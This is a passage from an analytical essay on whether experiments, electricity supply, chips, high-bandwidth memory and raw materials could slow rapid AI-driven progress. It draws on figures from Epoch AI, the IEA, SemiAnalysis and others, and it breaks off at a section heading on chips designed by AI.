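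A protein that binds its target must also work in cells, then in animals and people, before it can become a medicine, and each of these stages is slower and more expensive than a binding test.

### Simulation in place of experiments

Computer predictions can replace some physical experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold model has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that matching one year of its output by experiment would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of work.

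Even an imperfect simulation can greatly reduce the number of laboratory tests needed to find a working material. If ten of 1,000 candidate materials work, testing them all takes 100 tests per success. A simulation that keeps nine of the ten good candidates and rejects 95% of the bad ones leaves about 59 to test. The laboratory then needs fewer than seven tests per success, but it never makes the tenth good material.

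It is hard to know how often a simulation is wrong. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and many fields have no comparable collection of data. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but leaves out much of what drug designers need to know. DeBardeleben expects simulation to make new measurements and well-kept old ones more valuable, because scientists need them to find out where a simulation can be trusted.

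Simulations can become much faster. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* describes Samudra, an ocean model that simulates 1,000 years of climate in a day on a single GPU. But Samudra is an emulator that learns to imitate a slower model, so it can also copy that model's errors.

Computer scores can also improve without the designs getting better. After training a protein model with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI warned that computer-only tests of such models often have limited value, because it is unclear whether a better score means a more useful protein. The same caution applies to its November results, in which OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark by 43.7% to 27.8%. Nobody has yet confirmed that lead in a laboratory.

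### Choosing better experiments

When a laboratory does have to run tests, AI can help it choose which designs to test. In Anthropic's protein trial, Claude's first choice for a target bound to it 49% of the time, compared with 27% for all designs. A laboratory that tests only first choices therefore needs about two tests per binder instead of nearly four. It can't maintain that rate if it needs many different binders for the same target, because it soon has to test lower-ranked designs.

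AI can also get more out of each hour on an instrument. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* mentions researchers who used AI to scan the fine structure of brain tissue seven times as fast. A laboratory with one expensive microscope could examine seven times as many samples without buying another, if it could prepare them quickly enough.

Choosing experiments better doesn't remove the need for new data, though. If two theories fit all the existing measurements, no amount of reasoning about those measurements can show which is right. DeBardeleben considers the objection that agents clever enough to produce endless hypotheses should also be clever enough to pick the right ones. Because of this limit, the objection is only partly true. Careful ranking also carries a risk, since every experiment at the top of the list may rest on the same mistaken assumption. DeBardeleben proposes that laboratories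 reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong.

### Smaller tests and more robots

Miniaturisation reduces the material needed for each test. A vessel a tenth as wide in every direction holds a thousandth of the volume, so the same amount of reagent is enough for a thousand times as many tests. Some processes also get faster. The time a molecule takes to drift across a liquid grows with the square of the distance, so a tenth of the distance takes a hundredth of the time. But cells divide no faster in a small well. Human cells in a dish typically double about once a day, and growing a thousand times as many takes ten doublings, or about ten days. Results from small tests also may not hold at industrial scale, because a small vessel loses heat much more easily than an industrial tank.

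Scientists can sometimes avoid the wait by changing the experiment. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery taken from cells, without growing living cells for each test. GPT-5 designed the reaction mixtures, and Ginkgo's robotic laboratory tested them and returned the results. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates of tiny wells. The cost of making a gram of protein fell 40%, from $698, the previous best, to $422. However, the result covers only one protein, and people still had to handle reagents and help improve the procedures.

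Robots are less useful when the result is hard to interpret. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix powders, heat them and identify the products with X-rays. Szymanski and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, initially reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The dispute was about what the furnaces had produced, so more robots wouldn't have settled it.

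Adding robots also stops helping once the remaining tests depend on each other. If a project needs *N* tests in *r* successive rounds, each test takes time *w*, and the laboratory can run *n* at once, the shortest possible time is roughly

*T* = *w* × max(*r*, *N*/*n*).

A project that needs 1,000 week-long tests takes 100 weeks in a laboratory with room for ten at a time, and five weeks in one with room for 200. If the scientists need five rounds of tests because each round builds on the last, a laboratory ten times larger would still take five weeks. They could use the extra room to try more options in each round and so need fewer rounds, but many of those tests would be wasted.

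DeBardeleben thinks robotic laboratories will help most where researchers can standardise their samples and procedures, and least where they rely on fieldwork, rare events or a few very large facilities. Astronomers, for example, can't produce a supernova when they need one. Drug trials are somewhere in between. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could shorten recruitment by searching medical records for suitable patients. But patients would still have to take a treatment for two years to show whether it still works after that time.

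Making test chips is probably the most important slow experiment in an intelligence explosion. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, so developing a new manufacturing process that needs four successive rounds of complete test chips takes about a year, however many agents study the results. Engineers can shorten some rounds by running only the steps they want to study, and better simulations could replace others.

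## How fast electricity supply can grow

AI companies can easily afford electricity, which makes up only 5–10% of the cost of renting chips. Getting enough of it on time is harder, because power stations and high-voltage lines take longer to build than the data centres that need them. A new gas power station now takes at least four years, whereas a chip-making process can take a year to develop.

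### How much power AI needs

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. It projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity demand. These totals include data centres that store photos and run websites. Consumption at sites built for AI rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

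Epoch AI's figure of 30 gigawatts for AI measures peak capacity, not consumption. Epoch AI counted the AI chips that the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, added up their maximum rated power, and multiplied by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data centre. If all those chips ran at full power, they would need about as much electricity as New York State at its peak. Running at that rate for a full year would use 263 terawatt-hours, over half of the IEA's total for 2025. Actual use was lower because chips often sit idle and many of these arrived late in the year.

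The largest AI site is Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the power capacity of its computing equipment at about 946 megawatts, not counting cooling. Epoch AI reports that the largest site's capacity, measured this way, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

The United States has a large share of this capacity. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues, compared with the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025. Blanford's *Powering Intelligence* projects that data centres of all kinds will use 9–17% of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% today. In Virginia, the share could reach 39–57%.

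### From application to power

Suppose a developer wants grid power for a new 500-megawatt data centre in the United States. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the process. The grid operator first simulates the network at its busiest hour with the new site connected, identifies which parts would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading them. If the developer accepts that cost, the operator designs the physical connection and sends a second quote. The utility starts building only after the two sides sign an agreement.

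Power plants that signed grid connection agreements in 2023 had applied a median of 34 months earlier. Their median wait for a connection was 55 months, up from less than 20 in 2005. Data centres join a separate queue with a similar process, so these figures are only a rough guide to their delays.

Much of the queue consists of projects that nobody will build. Applying costs little, so developers request connections in several places and later drop most of them. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. When a developer withdraws a project, the operator may have to redo later studies that assumed the project's upgrades would exist. One restudy tripled a wind farm's upgrade bill, to $99 million, after the farm had started running. Many operators now study projects in groups, so that a single withdrawal matters less.

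A long queue is therefore poor evidence of how much power AI needs. In October 2025, data centres were seeking 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, whose record demand is 85.9 gigawatts. McKinsey's *Powering AI* found that requests from large users were nine times its forecast of demand from new data centres in 2030.

Even a project with a signed agreement has to wait for equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage between long-distance lines and local users, take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey reported in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). The largest ones, which connect power stations to the grid, take 144 weeks. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) describe utilities that promise a developer 500 megawatts for 2027 and later postpone delivery to 2029 because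 they can't get the equipment.

If the region has no spare power, somebody must also build a power station. Gas turbines used to arrive about 18 months after they were ordered and now take three to four years. The table compares these waits with the time needed to build the data centre, which Epoch AI (2025) puts at two years or less for some gigawatt-scale sites. The figure for major grid works comes from *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026).

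| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | 2 years or less, at best |
| Application to signed agreement (power plants) | 34 months |
| Large transformer | 2.5 to 2.8 years |
| Gas turbine | 3 to 4 years |
| Complete gas power station | at least 4 years |
| Major grid works | 5 to 15 years |

Some of these steps can overlap, especially if the developer orders equipment early. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their power.

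Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis tracked 40,000 American generators to estimate how much firm capacity the country is adding. Firm capacity is power a grid operator can count on when demand is highest. They expect additions of about 15 gigawatts a year, rising to more than 20 by the end of the decade. Data centres alone will add about 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026, and the new supply also has to serve factories and other growing users. Spare capacity has covered the gap so far, but they expect it to run out by 2027. PJM, the largest American grid, has already fallen about 6.5 gigawatts short of its reliability target in an auction for 2027–28.

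Peak capacity is scarcer than energy. In the high-demand scenario of Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026), the US adds little new generation by 2030, and existing gas and coal plants run for more of the year instead.

### Gas power on site

A developer can avoid much of this wait by generating electricity at the data centre (behind-the-meter power). When xAI opened its first Memphis site in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only eight megawatts, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. Ostrovsky cites a 140-megawatt xAI data centre that opened in 122 days.

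On-site power needs more equipment than grid power. A grid has hundreds of generators, so when one fails the others make up the difference, but an isolated site has to provide its own spares. AI training also makes demand swing sharply within a second. The IEA finds that a reliable on-site gas plant needs 30–70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. A 1,000-megawatt site with 50-megawatt turbines would need 26 to 34 of them instead of 20, so leaving the grid makes the turbine shortage worse.

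Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and new buyers now face delivery dates after 2030, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Datacenter developers have turned instead to large piston engines, which utilities rarely want, and to fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. The engine maker INNIO plans to raise its annual output from 3.5 gigawatts in 2025 to about 10 gigawatts by 2030.

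Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site AI power, but they expect on-site plants to be powering only about three gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of 2026. The IEA's estimate for 2030, 15–27 gigawatts, is also well below the firm orders. In mid-2026, *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026) listed 47 gigawatts of planned American projects, and the IEA found from satellite tracking that only about a fifth of such projects had started clearing land or building.

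Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows why power can take so long to arrive after it is ordered. The developers first proposed two gas plants, each with emissions just below the level that triggers a full federal review. The state doubted that it could enforce such tight limits, and more than 7,000 public comments followed. In April 2026 the developers withdrew the plan and switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide. The state's Supreme Court paused the new permit process in August. That month the pipeline company, which still had no approved route, also missed its deadline and postponed the start of gas deliveries to February 2027.

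### Whether money can buy power sooner

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Mark Zuckerberg has likewise said that Meta would build larger training clusters if it could get the energy. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of a 47-gigawatt shortfall in the United States by 2028.

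In a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky argues that a company that can afford chips can probably afford power too, even from an expensive source.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an isolated site with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, while selling AI services from that site can bring in $100 billion a year at a gross margin above 90%. The plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. The revenue figure must be a best case, because 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at that rate would earn around $3 trillion a year, far more than the industry does. But even with a tenth of the revenue, the plant would pay for itself in about 200 days, so a company should be willing to pay double for electricity that arrives a year earlier.

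Some of the extra money goes to deals that add little or no supply. Some developers now buy other people's places in the queue for turbines. In one deal, the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% with all costs included. That buyer gets power years earlier, but the factory makes no more turbines. Contracts with existing power stations mostly redirect electricity that other customers were using. Texas regulators had approved two such contracts by May 2026, on condition that the plants return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes when the grid operator needs it.

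Money can add supply when it pays for equipment that would otherwise go unused or that nobody would have made. The growth in engines and fuel cells is the best evidence for Epoch AI's view. Holbrook and colleagues now count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year ago. But new factories take time to build, and paying more can't quickly produce trained workers to install the equipment. Holbrook and colleagues expect American data centre construction to be 288,000 workers short in 2027. The country has only about 10,200 boilermakers, who assemble the high-pressure parts of the most efficient gas plants.

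Epoch AI is therefore right that price won't stop a rich company from getting power, but the industry still has to wait for construction. Even so, the IEA reports that the capacity of large AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, or about doubled each year. Much of that growth relied on spare grid capacity that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect to run out.

### Solar power, flexible demand and several sites

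Solar power doesn't require turbines or pipelines, but developers still need a supply at night. If solar panels run a one-gigawatt data centre directly for eight hours a day, batteries must cover the other 16. Works in Progress cites a cost of $1,300 per kilowatt for batteries that last four hours, so four sets would cost $5.2 billion. That exceeds Holbrook and colleagues' price for a whole on-site plant, and it doesn't include the panels or backup for a cloudy week.

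Solar power and batteries can save fuel on the grid without adding much firm capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add more than 20 gigawatts of each every year. But solar farms in the same region produce most of their power at the same time, so each new one helps less at sunset. Similarly, once a grid has enough four-hour batteries to cover its short peaks, the remaining danger is a longer shortage, which more of the same batteries can't prevent.

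Flexible demand could free much more capacity. Grid operators build for a few hours of extreme demand each year, so much of the system is idle the rest of the time. Works in Progress cites a study that found room for 76 gigawatts of new demand across most of the United States if the new users disconnected for 22 hours a year, a few hours at a time. A data centre that switched off completely for those hours would lose 0.25% of its annual computing. If it waited a year for a guaranteed supply, it would lose as much computing as it would through 400 years of these interruptions.

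AI companies can probably tolerate this. Meta aims for only 99% uptime at many of its AI data centres, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, which allows almost 88 hours of downtime a year. A company could also use batteries or backup generators to keep running. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that developers are becoming more willing to accept flexible terms.

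The rules are changing more slowly than the incentives. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that no framework rewards large users for cutting demand when power is scarce. Texas has gone furthest in changing its rules. Since July 2026, a data centre there can connect at full size before the grid is ready if it lets the grid operator reduce its supply during shortages. A site with its own generators can also promise never to take more than a fixed amount from the grid. Even so, the 76 gigawatts are spread over many regions, and a particular site may still need a new line or transformer.

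Companies could also look for smaller amounts of power in many places. If the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would need about ten gigawatts for its computing equipment in 2029, more than any American power station can produce. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a way to divide a ten-gigawatt training run among 23 sites near gas plants with spare capacity.

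Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch of text. The sites would then combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. Epoch AI assumed a run of 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, or about 1.8 million updates. Finishing in 100 days would leave 4.8 seconds for each update. Sharing the results over a 4,800-kilometre fibre network would take less than a quarter of a second per update, so the run would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

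Epoch AI concludes that power is unlikely to slow AI's growth much. Its calculation shows that no single place has to supply ten gigawatts, but the total demand stays the same. The power plants in the calculation are often idle because they exist to meet peaks in demand, so data centres would have to cut their use at those times. Spreading the work across sites is easier for automated research than Epoch AI's example suggests, because small experiments and individual agents fit inside one site and rarely need to exchange data with another.

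### The United States and China

China has much less trouble supplying electricity. Fortune (2025) quotes Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, who toured the country's AI hubs and found that people there considered energy a "solved problem". China's Eastern Data and Western Compute programme, begun in 2022, moves data centres from the crowded east to western provinces with plentiful power and cooler weather, according to the Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America’s hidden arms race with China*.

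Plentiful power hasn't given China more computing. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. According to the University of Washington analysis, the United States is short of power and China is short of chips. China can partly compensate by running more of its less efficient chips, but only if it can make enough of them.

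The contrast also shows that slow electricity growth isn't inevitable. Chinese officials plan power and computing together, whereas American developers rely on separate utilities, regulators and private investors. But even if the American government copied China's approach today, the first new power lines and power stations would still take years.

### How much a power delay would slow computing

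Computing capacity grows when companies get more electricity or when chips do more work with each unit of electricity. Computing capacity recently grew about 2.6-fold in a year, while chips became about 1.4 times as efficient. Dividing 2.6 by 1.4 suggests that AI's power capacity grew about 1.9-fold. The largest site shows a similar gain in efficiency. According to Epoch AI, its power doubles every ten months and its computing capacity every seven, so its computing per unit of power grows about 1.4-fold a year.

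A delay of fixed length would slow growth only temporarily. Suppose that from now on, half of all new power arrives a year late. In the first year, power grows by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9, and computing roughly doubles instead of growing 2.6-fold. In the second year, the first delayed power arrives and growth returns to its old rate. The industry stays about 23% below its original path but falls no further behind. Growth slows permanently only if the delays keep getting longer or builders can't keep increasing the amount they add each year.

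The table shows how slower growth in power would matter over three years if efficiency keeps improving at 40% a year. The third row uses the IEA's projection that AI data centres' electricity consumption will triple between 2025 and 2030.

| Growth in AI power | Per year | Computing, per year | Computing after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold | 18 times |
| Moderate slowdown | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 9 times |
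| IEA projection | 1.25-fold | 1.7-fold | 5 times |
| No new power | none | 1.4-fold | 2.7 times |

The lower rows slightly overstate growth, because better chips help only after companies install them, and with little new power companies would have to switch off old chips to run new ones. Computing would grow tenfold in about 29 months on the recent trend and in about 50 months on the IEA's projection. That projection also allows for shortages of chips and memory, so power alone should cause a smaller slowdown.

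The moderate row looks the most realistic. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it requires about 70 gigawatts of new power worldwide in three years. The 75 gigawatts of on-site equipment on order could serve roughly 44 to 58 gigawatts of demand, after subtracting the IEA's allowance for spare capacity. Grids in the United States and elsewhere could plausibly supply the rest, even if some orders fail. Continuing the recent trend would require more than 160 gigawatts, and meeting that need would probably also require widespread flexible demand.

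In this moderate case, a power shortage would leave the industry with about half as much computing after three years as the recent trend would give it. The shortage would affect a fast software intelligence explosion much less, because the explosion would run mainly on data centres that already had power. After six months, the shortfall in computing would be only about 10%.

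## Chips, memory and raw materials

Even a data centre with a power connection has to wait for chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million by late 2025, and leaders at most major AI companies still wanted more than they could buy. Each chip passes through several factories before reaching a server, so the slowest factory limits total output.

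### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. A company such as Nvidia, Google or AMD sends its chip design to TSMC, which builds the circuits in dozens of layers. For each layer, TSMC coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, and then etches or adds material according to the pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Finally, TSMC cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic.

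SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin memory dies and connecting them vertically. HBM feeds data to the logic dies and is the most expensive part of the chip. TSMC mounts the HBM stacks and logic dies on a base with very fine wiring, a step known as advanced packaging. Companies such as Foxconn and Quanta then assemble the finished chips into servers and racks. According to the IEA, a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households by 2027. Assemblers therefore also need liquid cooling and heavy power equipment.

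The last column of the table gives rough industry timescales, which vary by country.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | 1 to 2 years per machine ordered |
| Logic dies | TSMC | 2 to 4 years for a new factory |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about a year to convert a line, 2 to 3 years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 1 to 2 years |
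| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | months |

A stage of chip production can grow quickly when buyers badly need more of it, as packaging did. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. These companies could have got more logic dies by outbidding phone makers for TSMC's existing output, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for HBM. Epoch AI therefore concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks that year.

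Prices point to a severe shortage. They are better evidence than the 90% figure, because hardly anyone except AI companies uses HBM, so those companies would buy nearly all of it even during a glut.

### The memory shortage

The IEA expects the HBM shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. Samsung's chief financial officer expects the wider memory shortage to deepen in 2027 and continue through 2028, according to *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026).

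The shortage spread because HBM competes for factory space with ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. A gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer area as one of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM that a factory adds for AI means about three fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for other buyers.

DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high (4.69 / 1.04). Part of the rise comes from the shift to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which costs more per gigabyte. Even so, shipments were limited almost entirely by supply.

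High prices will pay for new factories, but memory makers have reason to be careful. Their industry has a history of shortages followed by gluts, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) identifies overcapacity as a risk this time too. A company that starts a factory today has to guess how much AI companies will spend in 2029.

Meanwhile, higher memory prices mostly hurt people who want cheap devices. A shop manager in Hong Kong told the news agency AFP that the price of 16 gigabytes of memory had risen from HK$300–400 to HK$1,500, and that business had halved. Makers of inexpensive phones and computers are suffering more than premium brands, according to *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026). To see why, suppose the memory in a $100 phone costs $12 and the memory in a $1,000 phone costs $40. A 4.5-fold rise in memory prices would add $42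 (42%) to the price of the cheap phone and $140 (14%) to the price of the premium one.

Phone makers can respond by fitting less memory, and Lilly (2026), in *Could AI Memory Demand Wipe Out Budget Phones?*, expects both weaker specifications and severe shortages. Over nine months, the research firm IDC changed its forecast for 2026 phone shipments from a 0.9% fall to a 16.7% fall. These figures come from *Demand destruction is now measurable*, an AI-written report published by Hetzscholdt (2026), so they deserve some caution, but they fit the other accounts.

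So far, AI companies have outbid other buyers for memory. But memory makers can convert each production line to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only once, and once the existing lines are converted, making more HBM requires new factories.

### Why capacity for agents grows faster than computing power

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations, since Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

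These figures are for new chips, and the total stock grows at a slightly different rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it went from 1 unit to 3, the industry added 2 units that year. If additions then grew 2.5-fold, the industry would add 5 units in 2026 and bring the stock to 8, about 2.7 times the year before. This is close to the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI measured over the year to mid-2026.

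Over the same year, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. The gap exists because an agent often needs memory more than arithmetic. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the KV cache, a stored record of everything the agent has read so far. This cache grows large during long tasks.

Suppose a model's parameters take up 50 gigabytes and each agent's cache takes up one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for 30 agents. Each GPU in Nvidia's newer GB300 systems has 288 gigabytes, enough for 238 agents. The newer chip has 3.6 times the memory but can hold almost eight times as many agents, because the parameters take up the same space on both chips. Each agent would run about a third slower on the newer chip, which has to read more memory for each token. Total output would still rise about fivefold, although the newer chip is only about two and a half times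 as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, a common format for running models.

Large models run across many chips, so the connections between chips matter too. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that when a chip's memory is full, its arithmetic units and memory connections can both be underused, and that communication between chips is the next bottleneck. Li (2026) therefore built an index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that counts memory and communication as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI used this index to get the 4.6-fold figure.

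The best new hardware has improved much more than the average. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt, and allows software shortcuts that companies use in practice, such as reusing an agent's cache from one step to the next. In its first results, GB300 systems served about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200, according to Forkast. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin did up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300 in Nvidia's own tests. That is a manufacturer's best case, but even a tenth of the gain would be large.

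This trend matters for the argument about compute bottlenecks because training runs, which usually process large batches of text, depend more on arithmetic than agents do. At recent growth rates, automated thinking per unit of experiment compute rises by almost 80% a year. New hardware therefore makes experiments scarcer relative to researchers, even before software improves.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world could run from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It projects HBM shipments from 2025 to 2027, converts them into GB300-class chips, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can serve. With today's best models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, this would take about 33 million to 167 million of them.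 With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. The estimate counts hours and ignores the quality of the work, and some chips may sit unused until a data centre is ready for them. Epoch AI expects demand to exceed supply if current trends continue, especially for agents on long tasks, with higher prices for the best models.

### Raw materials

AI uses a small share of most raw materials. The table combines US Geological Survey production figures for 2024, estimates for 2030 from the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, and two rough calculations explained below it.

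| Material | Data centres' share of world supply | Largest producers |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2–3% | Chile mines about 23% |
| Gallium | about 10% by 2030 | China produces about 99% |
| Rare earths | about 3% by 2030 | China mines about 70% and refines more |
| Helium | probably a few per cent | United States about 45%, Qatar about 35% |
| Fresh water | about 0.02% | local supplies |

An often-quoted figure for a Microsoft data centre in Chicago is 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. At that rate, AI capacity of 30 gigawatts that grows 1.9-fold in a year would need about 730,000 tonnes of copper for the 27 gigawatts added. The world refines about 27 million tonnes a year. A new copper mine can take more than a decade to open, but AI companies can easily outbid other users. At $12,000 a tonne, the copper for a gigawatt costs about $320 million, much less than the $5 billion that Holbrook and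 colleagues estimate for an on-site power plant.

The water figure assumes that data centres remove all their heat by evaporation, which overstates what they use on site. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about 0.68 kilowatt-hours, so the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025 would evaporate about 0.7 cubic kilometres, compared with the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw each year. The global share would remain tiny even with the additional water that power stations and chip factories use to supply AI, but a single large site can strain a dry town's supply.

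Gallium is the clearest example of a material that is plentiful but comes mostly from one country. Manufacturers use it in efficient power converters, and refineries recover it as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The world mines about 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, with around 50 grams of gallium in each tonne. That is more than 20,000 tonnes of gallium, about 30 times what producers recover. China dominates production because its refineries installed the recovery equipment. Other countries could do the same within a few years, but not quickly enough to replace supplies in the month after an export ban. China also does most of the refining of rare earths, which go into the magnets of hard drives and cooling fans. The IEA reports that trade restrictions have already targeted both the minerals in advanced power electronics and the batteries that smooth out swings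 in AI's power demand.

Manufactured parts create even tighter dependence, since no other company can replace ASML or quickly replace TSMC. The United States and several allies have used this dependence against China by restricting exports of EUV machines and HBM. Huawei, which must use a separate manufacturing chain, made only about 6% of AI chips in 2025. China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

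### What the war in Iran tested

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 threatened the supply of helium, which has few large producers. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and find leaks. Qatar extracts about a third of the world's supply from natural gas and ships it out through the Strait of Hormuz, next to Iran. Large emergency stocks are hard to keep because liquid helium slowly boils away. The war also threatened gas supplies to Taiwan, where TSMC does most of its manufacturing. Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from imported gas, and about a third of that gas came from Qatar before the war.

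If either supply had been an immediate bottleneck, chip output should have fallen within months, but it doesn't seem to have. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This is weak evidence, because logic dies enter production about 16 weeks before the chips ship. Broadcom's third quarter ended around the start of August, so TSMC probably began many of those dies before the war or in its first weeks. The DRAM figures are more informative, because factories probably made most of the memory shipped between July and September after the war began, and shipments were still slightly higher than a year earlier.

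Output might have grown more in peacetime, and we can't tell from these totals how much stocks and other suppliers helped. Still, helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, so chipmakers can pay several times the normal price, and less wealthy buyers probably have to cut back first. Paying more wouldn't help if a conflict closed TSMC's factories, because there is no comparable supply to buy.

The IEA reports that data centres have been targets in conflict zones. It also reports that the energy crisis tied to the war could change where companies build data centres and which fuels they choose.

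### Making and replacing the hardware

Making an AI chip uses far less energy than running it. Nvidia reports a carbon footprint of about 1,300 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for a board with eight H100s, or 164 kilograms per chip. At 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, an H100 that runs continuously for 3.9 years uses about 51,000 kilowatt-hours. If each kilowatt-hour causes 0.4 kilograms of emissions, close to the American average, running the chip emits about 20 tonnes, and manufacturing adds less than 1% to that.

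Nvidia's figure leaves out the rest of the server and the building, which could make the true share several times higher. Manufacturing's share also rises as electricity gets cleaner. At 0.03 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt-hour, running the chip causes only 1.5 tonnes, and making it adds about 11%. For scale, TSMC used about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, mostly for products other than AI chips. That is about a twentieth of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

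The 3.9-year figure is Epoch AI's median time between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Individual chips ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Older chips usually remain in use for other work. Replacements are a small part of demand while the industry grows this fast. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, the stock of four years ago is only about 2% of today's. If growth stopped, replacing every chip after four years would require new chips equal to a quarter of the stock each year.

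### Better chips designed by AI

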